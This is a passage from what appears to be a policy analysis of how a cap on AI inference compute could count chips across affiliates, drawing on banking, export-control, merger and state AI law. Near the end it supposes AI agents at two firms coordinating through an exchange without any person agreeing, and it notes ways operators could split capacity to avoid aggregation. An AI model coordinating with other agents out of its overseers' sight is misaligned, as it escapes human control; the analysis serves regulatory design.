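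The requirement of adjacent land has also caused disputes. The EPA once decided that a gas-processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells, spread over 43 square miles, were adjacent because they worked together. In *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected this, holding that adjacency refers to physical distance. If legislators want an inference cap to cover distant clusters that work together, they should say so in the statute rather than rely on a regulator to interpret a word about location broadly.

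The industry condition would be nearly useless for AI, because a general-purpose model can write advertisements and search for new drugs on the same chips on the same day.

### Loans to a common enterprise

US banking rules limit how much a national bank can lend to one borrower. The usual maximum is 15% of the bank's capital and surplus, plus another 10% if readily marketable collateral fully secures the extra amount. A borrower could get more by borrowing through several companies, and 12 CFR 32.5 sets out when the bank must combine those loans.

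One ground for combining loans is that the borrowers form a *common enterprise*. Companies under common control do so if they also have substantial financial interdependence, meaning that at least half of one company's annual receipts or spending comes from dealings with the other. Suppose a bank has $100 million of capital and surplus and lends $10 million each, without such collateral, to a parent and its subsidiary. If the subsidiary earns 60% of its revenue from the parent, the bank must combine the loans, and the $20 million total is $5 million over its limit. If the subsidiary earns only 20% from the parent, the bank does not have to combine the loans under this test.

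The rule makes sense because a bank worries that several loans will fail together, and common ownership alone doesn't make that certain. It also covers some unrelated borrowers, such as those who all depend on the same source of money to repay. The bank must also attribute a loan to anyone who directly benefits from it, whoever signed for it.

A literal translation for AI might combine two affiliates if one got at least half of its inputs from the other. That test would be easy to calculate but often wrong. A single sentence from one cluster, such as the news that a line of research has failed, can redirect all the work on another. An annual average would also hide a joint operation that lasted a week.

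Besides limiting loans to borrowers that are connected in fact, the banking rules have a group limit that would be worth adapting. A bank's loans to a parent and its subsidiaries together generally cannot exceed 50% of the bank's capital and surplus, even if the companies are not interdependent. Under an inference cap, a hard ceiling for each group would be difficult to justify, because the largest companies already own far more than 100,000 H100s and use them for many unrelated purposes. A group total could instead determine which companies must submit to audits.

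### Copies of one model

The identical-strategies test raises the question of whether copies of one model should count together because they are copies. In futures markets, two funds with the same strategy can push a price in the same direction without communicating. Copies of a model may respond alike to the same question, but they usually answer different people's questions, and no one combines their work.

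Even the futures rule combines positions only when one person holds or controls them, so it doesn't combine strangers who happen to trade alike. An AI version of this rule wouldn't combine the thousands of unrelated operators that might download a public model, but it would still add up every conversation on a large company's chat service. Aguirre's concern about systems too fast for people to supervise gives little reason to add those conversations together.

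Identical copies would be more useful as evidence of coordination than as an automatic reason to count clusters together. If two affiliated clusters run the same model with the same instructions on parts of the same problem, the regulator could require their operator to show, with network records and the kind of firewall that traders use, that they don't exchange results. Counting copies together automatically would be simpler, but it would penalize a company for serving two sets of customers with one model, even though two different models of the same size would do just as much computation.

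### When control and a link don't coincide

Both the PURPA test and the air-permit test require common control as well as a link. Applied to AI, they would not count Quarry and Elm together, even if the two ran a single model on 140,000 chips, because they have no common owner. To combine their chips, a cap would need to accept an agreement as an alternative to common control, as section 150.4 does. Common control or a general agreement to cooperate would still not be enough without a link.

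The remaining question is who bears the burden of proof. Section 150.4 makes a 10% owner count all of a company's positions unless the owner can show independence. This is efficient when the owner has the records, but Birch, which owns 30% of Elm, might be unable to get Elm's. It would be better to put the burden on whoever can decide what the chips run, and to require minority owners to disclose their stakes so that the regulator knows where to look for links.

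## Export rules and AI laws that already count by corporate parent

US export law already makes suppliers of AI chips look up their customers' corporate parents. Since November 19, 2026, exporters of advanced chips have needed a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies a lot of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. Suppliers must also check whether several data centers are linked, because linked sites count together. This appears to be the closest thing in force to an aggregation rule for computing power, although it is a licensing rule rather than a cap and concerns only some nationalities.

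### Why renting needed its own rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls. In 2009 it said that those controls did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent access to one in Malaysia.

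The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which contains the new rule, explains that advanced chips already needed a license if the recipient's ultimate parent was headquartered in a restricted country. The Shanghai company therefore gained nothing by setting up a Malaysian subsidiary to buy the chips, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian data center with no Chinese owners.

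The new rule, 15 CFR 744.24, covers customers from Macau and about 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Suppliers need a license if a data center will give such customers direct or indirect access to more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. Officials decide applications case by case.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. An owner or operator who took no part in the original export may still need a license if their data center later starts supplying that much computing power to these customers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centers that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. An inference cap would need a similar continuing duty.

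This threshold also covers inference, unlike the training thresholds in AI law, because the bureau wants to control computing power that could train or run advanced models.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. At 16 bits, the threshold converts as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s

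An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the export threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* supports this conversion by equating 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is about 130 times the export threshold. Even his proposed reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s is slightly above the export threshold.

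TPP could also solve part of the precision problem behind Aguirre's ratio of ten H100s to one B200. If that ratio compares the B200's speed at 4 bits with the H100's at 16 bits, their TPPs are 40,000 and 16,000, so a B200 counts as only 2.5 H100s. Operators would then gain less by choosing the precision at which they report their speed. At 16 bits, Aguirre's cap equals 1.6 billion TPP.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures what a chip can do at full speed, while Aguirre's causal definition counts only the computation that contributes to an output. A regulator can check capacity by reading a contract and counting chips, without seeing anyone's data. But if an operator keeps half of its chips idle as a reserve, its system would appear, by capacity, twice as fast as it is.

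US officials had earlier planned to use TPP for quotas. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, many countries could each have imported 790 million TPP of chips over a set period, or twice that under an agreement with Washington. Some approved companies would have had their own cumulative allocations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Country quotas would be a poor model for an inference cap because unrelated companies in one country would have to share an allowance, while one developer could link clusters in several countries and use an allowance in each.

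### One customer or all of them

Suppose a data center in Thailand rents 5 million TPP to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. The data center is well below the threshold if it applies to each customer separately, but if it applies to all such customers together, the total is 15 million TPP and the suppliers need a license.

The bureau's explanation is unclear about whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to customers combined. It refers in one place to computing power supplied "to or for an entity" and in others to "companies". Wiley's summary uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster's uses the plural. A separate threshold for each customer would fit the aim of stopping any one developer from training or running a powerful model, while a combined threshold would better limit how much computing power China as a whole can rent.

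Suppose instead that the Thai data center has two customers, each renting 8 million TPP, and both are subsidiaries of the same Chinese company. The rule covers both because it determines a customer's nationality by where its ultimate parent is headquartered, but it doesn't necessarily combine their rentals into a total of 16 million. The words "to or for" may provide a basis for combining them if both subsidiaries are working for the parent. An inference statute should state explicitly that chips count toward the ultimate parent's total whenever they serve the same system.

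Joint ventures are also hard to classify by nationality. Cedar has two ultimate parents under the merger rules, Alder and Quarry. If Alder were American and Quarry Chinese, Cedar would be both an American and a Chinese company. The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies with an American ultimate parent. Exporters must file monthly reports to use this exemption (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Under the merger definition, Cedar would both qualify for the exemption and be a restricted customer. An inference cap avoids this conflict because it can count Cedar's chips toward both parents.

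Chip exporters and data centers must check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. This check is broader than a search for the ultimate parent and might reveal a 30% shareholder such as Birch. An inference regulator could build on these checks. The main change would be collecting the same information about every large customer, whatever its nationality.

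### When data centers are linked

The threshold applies to computing power from a single data center or from several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 7 million TPP at each of two linked sites, it has access to 14 million and the suppliers need a license. If the sites are not linked, each stays below the threshold. The company could apparently rent 11 million TPP at each of ten unlinked sites, 110 million in total, without the suppliers needing a license.

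This link test suits computing better than the distance tests for power plants and air pollution, but its definition fits an ordinary cloud service better than a single AI system. A chat service that spreads its users across three sites will usually balance workloads, share resources and keep copies of its data at each one, so the sites would probably count as linked even though the conversations are unrelated. Two research clusters whose AI agents exchange one short report an hour might not meet the definition, even if each report changes what the other cluster does next.

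In export control, the mistake about the chat service only leads to a license application. The same mistake would be unacceptable under an inference cap, so the statutory test should be whether the sites are working on the same task. Shared storage or load balancing should only be a reason to examine the logs.

The word "and" in the definition may also create a gap. If sites are linked only when they do all three things, an operator could run one model across two sites and avoid linking them by not replicating data. A cap would need a definition that links sites whenever they work together on one task.

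Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity they supply to restricted customers from the rest. Operators would probably separate their capacity in a similar way under an inference cap. If the separation is real, a regulator should welcome it, because the cap is meant to produce several smaller systems.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see in online shops and on social media, do not need a license under the new data-center rule because the bureau says they don't pose the same threat to national security. Companies must use the computing power only for these systems and meet reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

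A similar exemption could keep an inference cap from shutting down large consumer services, but enforcing exclusive use would be hard. A cluster that ranks videos during the day could run AI agents at night with no change to its chips or owner. Regulators would need records of every job, and with those records they could apply Aguirre's causal definition directly instead of keeping a list of approved uses.

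### Objections and early effects

Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the aggregation method among the main issues they should consider raising. The firm also thinks some of the bureau's statements about earlier deployments can be contested. For years the published position was that remote access needed no license, so operators have reason to object if officials now treat old rental agreements as suspect.

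China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) collects reports that NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. The separate license requirement for Southeast Asia and congressional scrutiny of chip smuggling probably explain much of this caution. But the aggregation rule is vague, and a supplier that can't tell whether two customers or two sites count together has a strong reason to refuse both. Under an inference cap, such caution would leave lawful capacity idle.

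The rule also covers only exports and transfers within foreign countries, which leaves a large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. An inference cap would have to cover chips that never cross a border.

### The 50% Affiliates Rule

BIS also keeps lists of foreign organizations that cannot receive certain American goods without a license. A listed company can get around this by ordering through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more.

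The rule is not in force. The government suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, after trade talks with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. The reasons were diplomatic, so the suspension is little evidence of whether the rule works. Officials have had only about six weeks of experience with it.

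According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, officials add together the stakes of all listed owners, even if the owners appear on different lists. A business therefore falls under the rule if two listed companies each own 25% of it, although neither would control it under US merger rules.

In a chain of companies, the calculation starts again at each level. If listed parties own at least half of a company, that company's whole stake in the next one counts; otherwise, none of it does. The examples below, the first of which is Kharon's, apply this method to company C and to company D, in which C owns shares.

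| Ownership | Listed owners' proportional share of D | Would the rule cover D? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed parties own 35% and 15% of C, and C owns 50% of D | 25% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 49% of C, and C owns all of D | 49% | No |
| A listed company owns 49% of C and 30% of D, and C owns another 60% of D | 59.4% | No |

The last result is hard to defend because only the listed company's direct 30% stake in D counts, even though its economic interest is almost 60%. Merger review has the same weakness, which would be tolerable in an inference cap only if the regulator could also consider who decides what the chips run.

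Adding the stakes of unrelated owners makes sense under the Affiliates Rule because the government wants to keep the goods from all of them, but it would make little sense under an inference cap. If two rival laboratories each owned 25% of Elm, knowing that their stakes add up to 50% would not help determine whose total should include Elm's 80,000 chips. A cap should add stakes only when common control or an agreement already makes the owners count as one.

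The restrictions also extend from a listed company only to the businesses it owns, not to its parent or its parent's other subsidiaries. That is reasonable for a blacklist, but under a cap, the four subsidiaries of the firm with 300,000 H100s would be counted separately, because none of them owns another. To count them together, the regulator would have to trace ownership up to the parent and then down again.

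The Affiliates Rule does not cover a company on the basis of control alone, so it would miss a firm that manages four clusters for outside investors. A large minority stake or shared leadership is only a warning sign that obliges an exporter to investigate further. The remote-access rule is more useful here because its due diligence covers control as well as ownership.

The best idea to borrow from the Affiliates Rule is its treatment of missing information. An exporter that knows listed parties own part of a customer must find out how much they own. If it can't verify the percentage, it has to get a license before going ahead, so a buyer with an opaque ownership structure faces delay.

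An inference statute could forbid cloud providers to supply more than 10^18 FLOP/s (Aguirre's reporting level, or about 1,000 H100s) to a customer whose ultimate parent they can't identify. This would inconvenience some honest companies with complicated investors, but few customers need that much compute at once, and those that do can usually afford to document who owns them. Providers should have to ask every customer of that size, because a duty that began only when they already knew something about the owners would reward them for not looking.

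### Affiliates in state AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It uses the usual definition of an affiliate and places its heaviest duties on *large frontier developers*, which develop very large models and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer of such a model with $50 million in annual revenue therefore qualifies if its parent has revenue of $10 billion.

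The act adds up the affiliates' revenue but not their computation. It covers a model if its training, including later stages such as fine-tuning, takes more than 10^26 operations. If two affiliates each train a separate model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the act covers neither model, whatever the group's revenue. This is sensible, since two models trained separately are not one larger model. An inference cap could likewise use corporate ties only to decide which companies have duties.

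SB 53 doesn't define control by a percentage. This vagueness causes few problems in a revenue test because the best-known developers, or their parents, earn far more than $500 million. It would cause many more under a cap, where whether Elm's 80,000 chips counted toward Alder could depend on how control is defined.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act in December 2025 replaced that test with annual revenue of $500 million, as in California. Revenue is less relevant to an inference cap than computing spend, because it is a poor guide to how fast a company's systems run.

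### How AI companies screen their customers

AI companies have adopted ownership tests of their own. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. The test applies wherever the customer is located. A business that is exactly half Chinese-owned, such as an equal joint venture, would not meet this test but would meet the 50% test in the Affiliates Rule.

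Anthropic's rule determines who may use its models, but enforcing a cap would also require measuring how much each group of customers uses them. A developer that asks a customer about its parent already has the information needed to group that customer's accounts. However, customers can give false answers or open accounts in other names.

Chip suppliers can impose similar conditions. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* in November 2026 that NVIDIA's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota. If the quota refers to computing power, a data center with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, more than 60 times the threshold in the federal rule. A percentage quota is a poor way to limit a system because the permitted amount grows with the size of the data center.

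### Grouping chips without asking who owns them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that groups chips by location and connection, regardless of who owns them. A *covered chip cluster* is a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or a network lets them perform workloads together.

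The table applies the export rule's definition of linked data centers and MIRI's definition of a cluster to the same four arrangements. The answers are interpretations, since no authority has ruled on any of these cases.

| Arrangement | Linked under the export rule? | One cluster under MIRI's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarry and Elm run one model over a fast connection | Probably, if they also replicate data | Yes |
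| Two rivals keep unconnected chips in one building | No link needed, if the building is a single data center | Yes |
| A chat service balances its users across three distant sites | Probably | Probably |
| Agents at two distant sites exchange short reports on a shared task | Probably not | Probably |

MIRI's definition better captures cooperation between independent companies. Quarry and Elm could not avoid it by holding no shares in each other. It also covers the agents that exchange short reports, because they perform a workload together, even though their traffic would never approach 25 gigabits a second.

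However, the definition is too broad for an inference cap. The draft treaty would place nearly all large collections of AI chips in facilities that governments monitor, and grouping two rivals who share a building does little harm for that purpose. Most commercial clusters would meet the 16-H100 threshold on their own anyway. Aguirre's limit is more than 6,000 times higher, so many clusters would exceed it only if the regulator added them together, and mistakenly grouping two rivals could force both to disconnect chips.

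A treaty can also let each government decide which company must act, because treaties bind states. A national inference cap would have to name the responsible company. That is easy for a cluster with one owner and one user, but regulators can't tell from a network cable between two data centers whether the developer, the host or the customer decided to run the system across both.

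## Who controls a deployment when developer, host and customer are different firms

The delivery company DoorDash has an AI voice assistant that depends on two other firms. Anthropic develops Claude, the model behind it, and Amazon runs the model on Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, uses DoorDash as an example of how businesses add AI to their products without training their own models. Most control tests identify who directs a company. No single company directs this whole system, so the rules for an inference cap would have to specify which company's total the deployment counts toward.

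### Four powers over one system

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its outputs. Claude is a closed model, which outsiders can use but not download, so only Anthropic can change its weights. If DoorDash had chosen an open-weight model, DoorDash or its host could alter its copy, and the developer could not take that copy back.

Amazon can start and stop the chips. DoorDash's instructions and software determine what the model does with each call. DoorDash can also stop sending requests, but Amazon's chips would then serve someone else.

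All three companies can profit. DoorDash presumably expects to save more than it pays for the service, Amazon earns money from hosting, and Anthropic from the use of its model. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic becomes more valuable. According to press reports cited by FTC staff, cloud companies receive part of the revenue when their partners sell access to models directly.

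The table applies tests from earlier sections to this deployment. Legislators wrote none of them for an inference cap, so the answers are approximate.

| What the rule asks | Where the question comes from | Whose deployment is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who developed the model? | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's |
| Who is the ultimate parent of the company running the chips? | US merger review | Amazon's |
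| Who decides how many chips the system uses and what they connect to? | The EPA's 2018 definition of control, adapted to AI | Mostly Amazon's |
| Who gets the computing power? | The export rule on remote access | DoorDash's |
| Who has a right to half of the profits? | US merger review of partnerships and LLCs | Probably nobody's |
| Who agreed to run the system together? | Securities law | Possibly all three companies' |

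Whether the cap applies to developers, hosts or customers matters a great deal for a drug company that owns no chips, licenses a model and rents 60,000 H100s from Quarry and 50,000 from Elm to run one search for new molecules. It hardly matters for a voice assistant, which is far below the cap. If the cap applied to hosts, the drug company's search would not put Quarry or Elm over it. If it applied to developers, the model's developer would have to add these 110,000 chips to those of all its other customers. Only the drug company's total matches the size of the system, which is 10,000 chips over the cap.

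The drug company is therefore the best party to hold to the cap, since it decided to use the two clusters together. But it can't measure the chips' use or switch them off as reliably as the hosts can, and neither host can see what the other supplies. A statute could make the customer responsible for staying within the cap and require hosts to meter large customers and disconnect them when the regulator orders it.

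One firm can also have different roles in different deployments. Amazon hosts Claude for DoorDash but also has a license to use Anthropic's models in its own products, where it is both host and customer. The law should therefore assign duties for each deployment rather than permanently label a company as a developer or a host.

### What merger authorities decided about AI partnerships

Cloud companies have invested billions of dollars in AI developers that buy their computing power, and merger authorities have had to decide whether these arrangements amount to control. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published the most detailed decisions. UK law recognizes three levels of control. The lowest is *material influence*, the ability to affect a company's policy, which means its strategy and how it behaves in its market. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine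 that policy, and the highest is a controlling interest, which is full legal control.

The table below draws on the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Alphabet is Google's parent company.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
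|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Over $13 billion; largest investor | $4 billion in notes convertible into nonvoting shares | Nonvoting shares and convertible notes |
| Rights | No board seat; ordinary investor protections; exclusive license with some exceptions | Consultation on major business issues; nonexclusive license | Consultation on major business issues; no board seat |
| Computing power | Microsoft was the only supplier until January 2025, then had first refusal on most new capacity | Amazon was the main supplier, but not the only one | Google was one of several possible suppliers |
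| Question | Had material influence grown into de facto control? | Did Amazon have material influence? | Did Google have material influence? |
| Finding | No | Undecided | No |

The investments have since changed. By January 2025, FTC staff counted $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google, based on public reports.

Percentages are harder to establish because the CMA left them out of its published decisions to protect commercial secrets. LexBlog, a legal commentary site, put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 49% during a German review in 2023. If that was Microsoft's share of the profits, it was one percentage point short of control under US merger rules. But FTC staff knew of no public disclosure of the type of ownership Microsoft had, and its profits from OpenAI were reportedly capped at $92 billion. The 49% figure also predates a restructuring that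 OpenAI was planning when the CMA made its decision, and the CMA did not know how large Microsoft's interest would be afterwards.

### Influence without control

The CMA opened its Microsoft investigation in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within days. Before he was reinstated, Microsoft hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but not driven them. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign.

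Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's supply of computing power was probably more important. The CMA found that Microsoft could use it to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that OpenAI had found it harder to sell its models and work with some companies that used rival clouds. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity, which let OpenAI get more computing power elsewhere, including from Stargate, a venture that planned to invest an initial $100 billion in data centers. The CMA relied partly on this change when it decided in March that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

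That investigation took 15 months, and its outcome depended partly on terms the companies had renegotiated six weeks before it ended. An operator under an inference cap could not wait that long to find out whose chips to count with its own.

OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decides how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work and commercial products. This is more relevant to a cap than most of the other evidence because it concerns what the chips run. However, OpenAI gave this account when it was denying that Microsoft had even material influence over it. Microsoft acknowledged during the investigation that it had had material influence since 2019, and OpenAI later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. A compute regulator should expect companies to change their accounts in similar ways when their allowance depends on who has control.

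The choice between influence and control had a large effect in another case. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, and took a nonexclusive license to its technology. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA estimated Microsoft's share of UK visits to chatbot websites to establish jurisdiction. It included visits to ChatGPT in that share because material influence over OpenAI was enough for this purpose. The combined share was 60 to 70%, of which Pi contributed no more than five percentage points.

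The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's in September 2024 and found six months later that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The findings are consistent because material influence is a lower threshold than de facto control. An inference cap based on material influence would count all of OpenAI's chips toward Microsoft's total. A cap based on de facto control would count at most the chips Microsoft hosts for OpenAI and would leave out those OpenAI got from Stargate.

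The CMA also held that hiring a team with its know-how can be a merger even if the buyer gets nothing else. This is broader than the American approach, under which NVIDIA and Groq did not file. The CMA's approach would add little to an inference cap, because know-how isn't computing capacity. Microsoft gained access to computing clusters in the Inflection deal, but the CMA said it could have reached the same conclusion without them. An inference regulator would be concerned almost entirely with the clusters.

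### Why the other findings differ

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because it had no jurisdiction. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies together supplied 25% of the UK market. Amazon therefore could not use this decision to prove to a compute regulator that Anthropic is independent.

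The CMA did make a finding on Google's influence over Anthropic. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and the CMA saw no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. Anthropic had also spread its purchases of computing power, with Amazon as its primary cloud provider. This is good evidence that no supplier controls Anthropic, but it doesn't reduce an inference regulator's need to add up chips across suppliers, because a developer that rents from several cloud providers can run a larger system than any one of them knows about.

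Two companies can be close enough for merger review without being affiliates, even under a single country's competition law. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review a deal that gives one company material competitive influence over another, even without control. Its *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* dates Microsoft's influence to 2019, or 2021 at the latest. Microsoft did not have to notify the authority, because OpenAI's activities in Germany were not substantial until 2023 and the authority could not establish that the relationship had deepened. The authority added that the companies were not affiliated under competition law, so their cooperation had to comply with the ordinary competition rules.

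The Bundeskartellamt similarly called the Inflection deal a de facto takeover in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), but it dropped the case because Inflection's Pi had too few German users.

EU officials applied a stricter test to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission did not consider the investment a takeover. The Decoder quotes Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, as saying that the key question was whether Microsoft had acquired control "on a lasting basis", and that it had not.

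The FTC's staff described terms in the three partnerships that are relevant to a compute regulator, though they reached no legal conclusions. Developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. Terms vary between the partnerships, but some let the companies place engineers in each other's offices and give the cloud company data on the models' performance and the developer's infrastructure needs. A cloud company with this much information about its partner might fail an AI version of the independence conditions for futures traders even if it had no voting rights.

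### One owner behind millions of conversations

Common control causes the most trouble when one company is developer, host and seller at once. Suppose such a company runs a chat service on 200,000 H100s for two million simultaneous users. Each conversation uses a tenth of a chip on average, or about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is a millionth of the cap. But the company owns every chip, can change the model and can end any conversation, so under a rule based on common control alone, the conversations count as one deployment at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is twice the cap, so the company must switch off half its chips.

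This seems unlikely to achieve much. Half of the users might lose their service, but the remaining conversations would be no slower and no easier to supervise. If 100 unrelated companies each ran the same service on 2,000 chips, all of them could continue, even though the public would still be having two million conversations with the same model.

The law needs either a second condition or an exemption. The company controls every session, so a better definition of control wouldn't solve the problem.

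The second condition could be a link, as in the rules for power plants, but the link has to be that the results of one computation feed into another. One person's request for a recipe doesn't affect the tax advice somebody else receives, so the two conversations would count separately. A test based on cables or load balancing would still count all 200,000 chips together, and one chip may process several people's requests at once.

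If a million conversations together reach the cap, a customer could reach it by opening that many sessions and having its own software combine the answers. The provider may not be able to see that the sessions are linked, because the link would be outside the chat service. The provider should therefore add up the inference that each customer and its affiliates use, and treat the total as one deployment unless the customer can show that the sessions are unrelated.

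The alternative is to count everything under common control and exempt isolated use. A session might be exempt if it is small, shares no working memory with other sessions and gives its answer to a person, not another AI. Aguirre suggests a comparable exception in the liability rules of Keep the Future Human. Developers of the most advanced AI would be strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even without fault, but ordinary liability rules could apply if their system was "passive", meaning it could do very little without direct human involvement.

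The two solutions differ mainly when the facts are unclear. If the law requires a link, conversations count separately until the regulator proves that they are connected. If the law instead exempts isolated use, conversations count together until the company proves that they are not connected. An exemption is easier to enforce, as are the UK's presumptions about takeovers, but a missing log could put an ordinary chat service over the cap. The regulator could reduce that risk by approving in advance how a service separates its sessions and checking samples afterwards.

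Some features would make sessions hard to classify. An assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations connects only that user's sessions. But if a service updated its model every few minutes using everyone's conversations, each answer could depend on computation done for millions of other users, and the case for counting the sessions separately would be much weaker.

### Asking what influenced the output

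Aguirre's causal definition largely avoids the problem of mass services because it does not depend on ownership. When DoorDash's assistant answers a caller, the count excludes other callers' conversations because they had no effect on the answer. The regulator can measure the system without deciding whether it belongs to Anthropic, Amazon or DoorDash.

But the rate depends on which outputs the regulator treats as a series. Suppose each conversation in the chat service produces one output a second, using 10^14 operations:

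one conversation: 10^14 operations ÷ 1 second = 10^14 FLOP/s

all two million: 10^14 operations ÷ 0.0000005 seconds = 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s

The second calculation treats the whole service as one series, with a new output every 0.5 microseconds. Aguirre's shortcut of using the cluster's total speed gives the same high figure. A statute that adopted the shortcut would bring back the problem that the causal definition avoids. The statute should say that a series includes only outputs that could influence one another.

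Ignoring ownership also leaves open who has to comply. In the DoorDash example, Amazon would probably be the custodian that reports under Aguirre's plan, but it can't see everything DoorDash does with the model's answers.

For harm caused by the most advanced systems, Aguirre proposes *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim recover the full damages from any one of the responsible parties. An inference cap could use the same principle for fines, which would give the developer, host and customer a reason to check on one another. But this would be unfair to the developer of a popular model, who can't supervise thousands of customers, and it wouldn't determine whose chips must be shut off.

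### Capacity under one command

The best argument for counting by owner is that use can change quickly. The chat company could suspend its free service one evening, load a research program onto all 200,000 chips and have one system running at twice the cap by morning. Until that evening, its records would show only small, separate conversations.

Companies already ration computing power between uses. In August 2024 Inflection announced a limit on how many messages free users could send to Pi. The CMA notes that Inflection wanted to relieve the strain on its chips while it built up its products for businesses. The limit was much milder than shutting down a service, but it shows that free users have little claim on a company's chips when the company has another use for them.

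The law often counts a power before anyone uses it, as EU merger rules do with decisive influence and US tax rules do with share options. Aguirre's own hardware plan is also based on capacity. The operator of a cluster joined by high-speed connections and capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", even if the cluster only ran a chat service. The governor would receive data from the chips and requests for more computation.

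A cap on owned capacity would prohibit the chat service and many large cloud businesses because of something they might never do. Owned capacity is also more than a host can freely redirect. To use its whole fleet for one task, Amazon would have to cut off DoorDash and many other paying customers, who would notice immediately and could sue. A company that mostly serves free users has fewer such obligations. A law that counts capacity should count the chips that a company can reassign without anyone else's consent.

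Whether to cap capacity or present use depends largely on how fast the regulator can act. If officials rely on quarterly reports, an illegal system could run for weeks before they hear of it, so capping capacity may be the only effective rule. If chips need permission to join a larger cluster, officials can leave the chat service alone and refuse the research program. Until such hardware is common, a reasonable compromise would be to cap linked use and require any company that can freely reassign more than 100,000 H100s to give notice before moving a large share of them to one task.

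Requiring permission to connect chips would still miss some research programs. AI agents that cooperate by exchanging short messages could use the chat service's existing connections, so the operator would never have to request a new one.

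## Coordination between AI agents that no person agreed to

Suppose Quarry's AI agents, running on 60,000 H100s, post parts of a research problem on an online exchange where agents offer each other work. Elm's agents, running on 80,000 H100s, take on some of them because their instructions reward useful results. For a week the two groups pass partial answers back and forth. Nobody at either company chose to work with the other or knew about the exchange.

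Under Aguirre's causal definition, this could be one system on 140,000 chips. But the tests for acting in concert check for an agreement, and no person made one. Antitrust law has long faced this problem, because it punishes competitors who agree on a price but not those who arrive at the same price independently. Pricing software has made the two cases harder to tell apart.

### Agreement and parallel conduct

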